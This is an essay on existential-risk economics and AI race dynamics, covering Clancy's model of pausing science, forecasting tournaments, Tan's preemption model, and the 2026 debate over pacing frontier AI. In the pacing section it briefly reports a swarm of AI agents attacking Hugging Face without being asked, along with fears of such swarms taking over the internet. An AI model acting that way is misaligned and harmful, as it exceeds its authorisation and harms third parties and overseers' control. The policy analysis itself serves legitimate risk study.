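Rich countries have spent more on safety as they have grown richer. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) cites the growing share of research and total spending that goes to health. The cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has also risen sharply since 1970. Pollution is the usual precedent for the existential risk Kuznets curve. It is more encouraging for smog than for carbon dioxide, because a city that cleans its own air gets most of the benefit, while a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with the whole world.

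Cars have become much safer per mile, but about 41,000 people still die on American roads each year. A rich country does not always choose to prevent the deaths it can afford to prevent.

Covid-19 provides better evidence that science responds to danger. Vaccines came into use within a year of the virus's discovery. One study that Clancy cites found that researchers started even more clinical trials than would be expected from the disease's potential death toll and the record of past diseases. About 5 percent of academic papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid. American funding for research on infectious diseases also jumped in response to AIDS in the 1980s, and again in the 2000s when officials feared bioterrorism.

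But the response to Covid came after the virus had spread worldwide, and the disease still caused about 10 million excess deaths in 2021. Science's good record is against dangers that people survive and can study, so it is only weak evidence about a disease that could kill almost everyone the first time it appears. Clancy points out that forecasters consider a survivable engineered pandemic much more likely than one that causes extinction, so a survivable one would probably come first and serve as a warning.

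### Spending less than ordinary rules justify

If greater wealth reliably led to greater safety, the United States should already be funding every precaution that is worth its cost to Americans. Shulman and Thornley tested this with the method that government agencies use to judge road safety and pollution rules. They considered only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and combined Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent over a decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

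They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion, and compare that with the value of the American lives it would save:

| | Cautious assumptions | Less cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
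| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of saving one life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Total value | $646 billion | $8 trillion |

The programme passes the test even on the cautious assumptions. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the case doesn't depend on valuing future generations. Its weak point is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk, which rests only on Shulman and Thornley's judgment. On the cautious assumptions, the programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even.

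Their argument about pandemics is stronger because it does not depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. If such pandemics strike about once a century, that reduction would mean preventing one in five.

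The United States is one of the richest countries in history, yet by its own standards it still spends too little on reducing risk. This is evidence against assuming that growth will automatically make people safe, though richer countries may still do better than poorer ones. Cooperation also matters, because a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious assumptions, but worthwhile if enough countries shared the cost.

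### Clancy's year without science

Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether paying for faster science could do more harm than good. He imagined pausing scientific research for one year and compared the futures with and without the pause. The danger he considered was that biology would advance until small groups could design viruses far deadlier than natural ones.

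With the pause, this dangerous period begins a year later. In Clancy's main model, it ends only when something else, such as very advanced AI, transforms the world, and the pause does not affect when that happens. The pause therefore shortens people's exposure to the danger by a year.

But they also lose the benefits of a year's research. Clancy estimates that incomes would be 0.25 percent lower from then on. World life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year, and he attributes 56 percent of the rise to science. He assumes these benefits take 74 years to reach the average person, with 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread around the world. A virus could spread in weeks, so he expects the danger much sooner, in about 15 years.

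He gives later benefits less weight because the world may change so much that past trends no longer apply. He puts the chance of such a change at 2 percent a year, mostly because of AI. This works like a 2 percent discount rate, although he values future people as much as those alive today.

A simplified version of Clancy's calculation shows roughly how much danger science could justify. A parent can delay the dangerous period by a year, which spares their child one year of exposure to an extra chance *d* of dying. If the child died, the grandchild would never be born, so that year puts two lives at risk. The delay costs the grandchild income worth 0.125 percent of a lifetime's welfare and health worth 0.261 percent. The two sides balance when

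2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%

which makes *d* about 0.19 percent. The parent should choose the pause only if the danger is greater than that. Clancy's fuller models put the break-even point at 0.13 to 0.15 percent a year, depending on how quickly medical progress slows.

To estimate the actual danger, he uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together specialists, whom its organisers called domain experts, and superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The tournament asked how likely engineered pandemics of various sizes were, and Clancy converted the answers into extra deaths per year. He measures the value of science by comparing a dollar spent on research with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The results from his model with slowing medical progress are:

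| Forecast | Extra risk of death per year | Value of a dollar of science |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | $69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | $68 |
| Domain experts | 0.0385% | $48 |
| Break-even | 0.13% | 0 |

The domain experts' figure is equivalent to another pandemic on the scale of Covid in 2021 about every two and a half years. Even at that rate, science is worth its dangers as long as humanity recovers each time.

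### Why extinction changes the answer

Extinction would also take away everything that could have come afterwards. Clancy's figures imply that the net benefit of a year of science, before counting that loss, is worth only 8 to 11 days of the welfare of everyone now alive. This sounds small because the benefits come late and he discounts them. An extra year of exposure to a small extinction risk can easily outweigh it:

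| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Net benefit of a year of science | 11 days | 8 days |
| The pause is better if the future is worth more than | 19,000 years | 95 years |

The last row measures the future in years of present world welfare. A 1 in 4,375 chance of losing 95 such years is an average loss of about eight days, which equals the benefit. Under Clancy's simpler health model, the thresholds rise to about 91,000 and 470 years.

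Many people would value humanity's future at more than 95 years of the present, so they should prefer the pause if the domain experts are right. If the superforecasters are right, only people who give enormous weight to the distant future should prefer it. Clancy calculates that a future much like the present, with incomes growing 1 percent a year, is worth 95 years at a discount rate of about 1.4 percent and 19,000 years at about 0.05 percent.

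Clancy still concludes that faster science is probably good. He gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being right. If they are wrong, he sees an even chance that the crucial discoveries have already happened, in which case a pause would be too late. He also sees an even chance that faster science would reduce the risk of extinction by producing defences sooner. This leaves about a 6 percent chance (a quarter of a half of a half) that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

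Clancy admits that a 6 percent chance of being wrong could still justify the pause if the loss were large enough. He declines to do the multiplication because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. The multiplication gives an extra extinction risk of about 1 in 70,000, which would justify the pause for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 years of the present. But it leaves out the equally likely case in which faster science prevents extinction, and including that case could reverse the conclusion.

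Clancy recommends speeding up science and reducing its risks as two separate goals, with exceptions for unusually dangerous work such as making viruses more harmful. His results are about science as a whole, so they do not rule out a ban on particular experiments. They also leave out risks from AI, because he focuses on universities and companies do most AI research.

### Superforecasters and specialists

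Clancy's conclusion depends heavily on whom to believe. The tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now a historical record. Participants made forecasts alone, debated them within their own group, and then debated them with the other group. The medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, remained far apart:

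| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

Four months of discussion barely moved either side, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

One of Clancy's reasons for trusting the superforecasters is that the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Another is that participants who were pessimistic about one danger tended to be pessimistic about the others too. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14 percent chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01 percent among the least worried third. Concern about AI should have little to do with asteroids,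 so Clancy suspects that pessimistic people are more likely to become experts on catastrophe.

The experts were not a random sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out. Only 14 participants specialized in biosecurity, so their median is a weak basis for a calculation as sensitive as Clancy's.

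The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated green technology. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

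These errors are a reason for caution about assuming that protective technology will keep pace with dangerous technology, although the sample is small. The results also weaken the case for preferring superforecasters because of their track record. They do not favour the specialists either, since accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to views about long-term risk. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, though the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

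### Later forecasts and the 2026 Delphi study

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have since given higher figures than either group. In 2025 they gave a 33 percent chance that the world's population will fall by at least a tenth within a five-year period before 2100. Combined with another of their forecasts, this implies a 7.6 percent chance that an engineered pathogen will cause such a fall.

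In a 2026 Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks over a much shorter period, the five years from late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations take no extra measures. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical safety measures, they still put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

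This study counts much smaller events as "catastrophic" than the other forecasts do. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Covid cost the United States alone 160 times that financial threshold. The study is therefore evidence that AI experts expect serious harm soon, but it gives no probability of extinction.

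The 24 risks also overlap, so readers can't add up their probabilities. A single AI-designed weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

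How researchers ask about very small risks can affect the estimates more than who answers. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude, according to a reader of the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested that.

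Rough forecasts can still support a decision if it would be the same across most of their range. The superforecasters' figures imply a risk per decade of about 0.13 percent for extinction and 1.2 percent for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people should lie between the two. On their cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's programme would then have to remove between a twentieth and a half of that risk to break even. This is plausible unless the risk is near the bottom of its range, and their argument for preparing for another Covid does not depend on these forecasts. Clancy's pause is much harder to judge, because the two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 140 and can lead to opposite answers.

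## Whether progress can be slowed, and who gains power if it is

In Clancy's thought experiment, all scientists stop at the same time. In practice, people who pause have to persuade or force others to pause too, and whoever forces them gains power. Scientists and governments have tried to hold back dangerous technologies before, with mixed results.

### What past restraint achieved

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. The first would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second would give them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. Researchers held off for about seven months, until the Asilomar conference replaced the pause with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of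 Health, which paid for much of the work, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It later relaxed them because the accidents people had feared did not happen.

Conditions were unusually favourable for a pause. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, most depended on a handful of public funders, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded in 1976. The scientists also knew roughly how long the pause would last and what would end it.

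Nuclear arms control had to work between enemies. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 ground-launched missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But these cuts came after four decades of building weapons, and both sides kept enough to destroy each other. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

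Without inspection, a country can sign a weapons ban and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The 1972 treaty banning them had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. Much of the work took place in an apparently civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Former participants in the programme have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too.

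The data centres that train the largest AI models are big and visible, like missile factories, but research on better algorithms is easy to hide, like work on anthrax. Unlike the biologists of 1974, AI companies would give up a great deal of money by waiting.

### Why rivals race

Suppose two developers compete for an AI worth 10. They split the prize if they move at the same speed, and otherwise the faster one takes it all. Careful development is safe, but if either side races, both face the same expected loss from a catastrophe. One developer's payoffs, with made-up numbers, are:

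| Expected loss if anyone races | Developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Be careful | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | Race | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | Be careful | 5 | −6 |
| 6 | Race | 4 | −1 |

When the expected loss is 2, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore race and get 3, although each would get 5 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is 6, a developer does best to be careful if the rival is careful too, so mutual restraint can last. Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly concluded in a 2025 RAND study that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

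Restraint still depends on trusting the rival. If the rival is racing, a careful developer does worse by 5 in both halves of the table, because one developer's care is not enough to prevent the catastrophe.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from a race that is already under way. Two players are close to launching an AI worth V to whoever launches first. It has a chance π of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player D, and launching costs I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

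Launch first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival launch: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether or not a player launches, so it cancels out when the player compares the two options. A player launches whenever V is greater than I/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

For example, let π be 80 percent, V 200, D 1,000 and I 10. A player who launches can expect to lose 50, but a player who lets the rival launch can expect to lose 200, so both want to go first. Doubling D to 2,000 raises the expected losses to 250 and 400, and launching is still better by 150.

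A player with no rival would launch only if the AI were worth more than 262.5. With a rival, the player would launch at anything above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. A planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice and wait until the AI was worth 512.5.

Good intentions can make the race worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Launching first then seems to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, which the developer values enough to launch even if the AI earned nothing. Tan attributes this reasoning to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects that description. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the company's "Race to the Top" means setting an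 example that competitors will copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The cancellation in Tan's model depends on the assumption that the rival will launch if the player does not. If the rival might also hold off, leaving both with nothing gained or lost, waiting is the better choice in the example when the chance of this is above 75 percent. If D is 2,000, a chance of about 38 percent is enough. A worse catastrophe therefore does encourage restraint if each side's decision can influence the other's. This agrees with the RAND result and is an argument for inspections and talks before the race reaches its last stage.

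Tan accepts that inspections would help early on, because a leader who knows that the rival is years from launching can take more time to work on safety. Near the end, however, inspections might show one side that it is about to lose, and tempt it to launch something unsafe first.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster will slow the race only if it leads to new rules that change the payoffs. Events in 2026 have begun to test this prediction.

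### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not say when anyone should use the tools to slow AI down, or for how long.

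On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which they had not been asked to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

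A limited disaster did change what the companies were asking for, but that does not seem to refute Tan. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported only a voluntary accord at the White House, with no new laws or real enforcement.

Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block dangerous training or releases. No one could use a much stronger model to improve the next one until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

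The AI Futures Project thinks this is far too little. Its reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an all-out attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Opponents of pacing distrust the companies' motives, fear China or think the danger is exaggerated. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

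| | Means of slowing AI | Length of delay | Assumption about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | International tools for pacing | Not specified | No country will slow down alone |
| Amodei | US law, coordination among democracies, talks with China | 60 to 90 days per major model; hopes for a year or two in all | The US lead, protected by export controls, leaves room for caution |
| AI Futures Project | Immediate pause, then an international agreement | Many years | The US lead is too short, so China has to agree |
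| Sacks | Companies' own choice, disciplined by product liability | None required by law | See Leavy's argument below |

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sacks's preference for liability over an approval system. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the argument about China and agrees with President Trump's view of AI as a contest to win.

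### How much time a slowdown would buy

A country that slows down alone, and speeds up again when its rival catches up, can gain only as much time as its lead. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and cuts its speed by half. China catches up after 18 months. By then the United States has made nine months' worth of progress, so it has gained nine months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would spread those nine months over a longer period but would not add to them.

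Amodei's extra year or two therefore requires a lead of that length, a way of slowing China, or China's agreement. He relies partly on restricting the sale of advanced chips. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he supports three bills for restraining China and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The AI Futures Project thinks no plausible lead would cover the many years it considers necessary. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the project would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

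The measures that companies have adopted or proposed so far would delay AI progress by much less than a year. Lifland estimates that waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the waiting periods began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it in place throughout. Its decision to postpone training its next model by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. All these estimates are very uncertain.

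Whether a short delay is worth having depends on how fast safety research progresses. Starting from an illustrative 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the risk left after various delays would be:

| Delay | Research cuts the risk by 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| 5 months | 19.1% | 15% |
| 2 years | 16.2% | 5% |
| 10 years | 7% | 0.02% |

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". The AI Futures Project does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. This disagreement about how fast researchers can learn matters more than the exact length of any pause, and neither side has a good measurement of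 that rate.

The danger of losing to China is also uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously give a country military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. If Bauschard is right, the race is less winner-takes-all than Tan assumes, and both countries have less reason to launch an unsafe system to be first.

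### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom's timing model often supports a short pause just before launch, but he also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most involve displacement, sudden catch-up, lost credibility or coercion.

A pause can move dangerous work instead of stopping it. Research could continue in secret, or in countries that cooperate less and care less about safety. If the rules exempted national security work, research could move into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. Even under an international agreement, some governments might cheat, and accusations of cheating could start a conflict.

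Supporters of a pause mostly answer that it has to be international. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement with the comment that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly can make things worse. Bostrom agrees that a well-verified international ban on all new frontier systems could avoid the shift to the military. But AI development could not then continue anywhere, so the ban would be more likely to become permanent.

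Progress could also jump when a pause ends. If companies stop training larger models but chips and algorithms keep improving, the first models after the pause may be far more powerful than the last ones before it. For example, if the computing power available for a training run doubled every year, a company could make its largest run eight times larger in one step after a three-year pause, and society would have no experience with the models in between. In the extreme case, the pause might last until people could run superintelligence on home computers, by which point no government could control it.

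The AI Futures Project wants to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, rather than block models that cross a capability threshold. A cap should reduce the problem because it would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of bigger models. But chips would still pile up, so ending a long pause safely would also require limits on how quickly companies could expand their training runs afterwards.

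Badly timed warnings can damage the credibility of later ones. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. If governments ignore calls for a pause and nothing terrible happens, the people who called for it will look foolish. This can happen even to excellent forecasters, since nine times in ten, no disaster follows a correct warning of a 10 percent risk. Bostrom also fears paperwork that replaces real safety work, campaigners who turn violent, and AI companies that unite against their critics.

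The July signatories risk less of their credibility by asking for inspections and agreements before deciding to use them. They can be right that these are needed even if nobody ever has to order a pause. Lifland also values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice. The AI Futures Project risks more of its credibility by calling for a pause now, but it hopes that pausing early would show China that the United States is serious.

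A government strong enough to enforce a pause could turn oppressive, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom thinks the worst case is a tightly enforced global regime, which might drift towards totalitarianism. The risk is much smaller if a leading company uses its own lead to pause, because that pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom thinks any such lead is now a few months at most.

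He also describes a compromise that pause supporters could accept as a first step. The United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle. These inspections would become less reliable as dangerous models became cheaper to train.

Bostrom's list shows that a pause needs careful design, but he does not estimate how likely any of the failures are. Some of these failures also rule each other out, since a pause that collapses within months cannot become permanent. A list of the ways racing could go wrong would be at least as long.

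### How restraint can favour the largest companies

Sacks calls Amodei's plan an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the many businesses making small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would need twice that revenue.

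People who want regulation share some of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race whose pace its chief executive wants to set. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Amodei's September essay gives them some support. He recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage", and if all developers slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead.

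Other parts of his plan do not fit the accusation well. Companies that capture a regulator usually want protection from lawsuits and from stricter local rules. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he says that complying with federal law should not shield a company from liability. His waiting period would also hold back the leading companies most, because they have much stronger models to deploy.

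A company's motives do not determine whether its proposal is good. A law that applied only to the few developers of the most powerful models would largely meet Sacks's objection about costs. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and the law would not cover these. Regulating them strictly would create the burden on small businesses that Sacks describes.

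Strict licensing could concentrate power further by letting officials decide who may develop advanced AI. A military exemption would let the government keep building systems it had forbidden everyone else to build. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The AI Futures Project supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably.

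### How speed can favour them more

A fast race also favours large companies. Training a leading model often costs more than $100 million, and investors prefer to give that much to companies that are already ahead. Start-ups that cannot afford the chips cannot compete, even if no regulation keeps them out.

If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead in time can become a large lead in research capacity. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest rival. If the amount of research its AI can do doubles every year, it has 1.4 times the rival's capacity. If the amount doubles every three months, the same six-month lead gives it four times the capacity, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. Slower progress would narrow this gap in capacity even if regulation kept the companies six months apart.

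Moderate restraint and unrestrained speed therefore tend to concentrate power in different ways. Costly rules may leave a market with three or four large companies, which can still compete with and check one another. Very fast self-improvement could leave one company or government that nobody can check. This danger also dominates the debate about a single AGI project. Speed is the greater threat to a balance of power if such runaway progress is a real possibility, but heavy licensing is the greater threat if progress stays gradual and rivals keep up, as they mostly have so far. A long global ban would instead give power mainly to whoever enforced it.

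### Designs that slow the race without crowning a winner

Small differences in the rules can change who benefits. Suppose one company uses 1,000 units of computing power for AI research and another uses 80. A rule that halves everyone's research computing leaves them with 500 and 40, so the large company still has more than twelve times as much. A cap of 100 units per company cuts the large company's computing by 90 percent and does not affect the small one. Both rules slow the most advanced research, but only the cap reduces the large company's proportional lead.

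| Design | How it slows the race | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts in research computing | Slows everyone | Preserves the present ranking |
| The same cap for everyone | Slows the largest developers most | Narrows the leaders' advantage |
| Waiting period for much stronger models | Delays their use in AI research | Gives followers some time to catch up |
| Deposit before launch | Makes an unsafe launch expensive | Favours developers with spare capital |
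| Sharing the winner's gains | Reduces the reward for being first | Spreads wealth if the winner pays |

The last two designs are Tan's remedies for the suicide region. In one, a developer would put money into an independent account before launching and lose it if the system launched without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Unlike Buterin's liability proposal, this would not depend on anyone surviving to sue. To make developers as cautious as the planner, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, or 2,000 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but says smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe launches. The deposits would have to increase with the model's power, or they would keep out the small developers Sacks wants to protect.

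Sharing the gains deals more directly with both racing and concentration. If the runner-up is sure to get half the AI's value, going first brings no advantage, and each side can decide whether launching is worth the risk. In the example, the runner-up's share would have to be about 49 percent to make the players as cautious as the planner. A proposed "windfall clause" would commit companies in advance to sharing exceptional profits from AI. Competing governments would also have to share security and influence, which are harder to divide than money. They would need to reach an agreement and set up a way to enforce it before anyone knew who would win, because a winner as dominant as the one Tan assumes could ignore the agreement.
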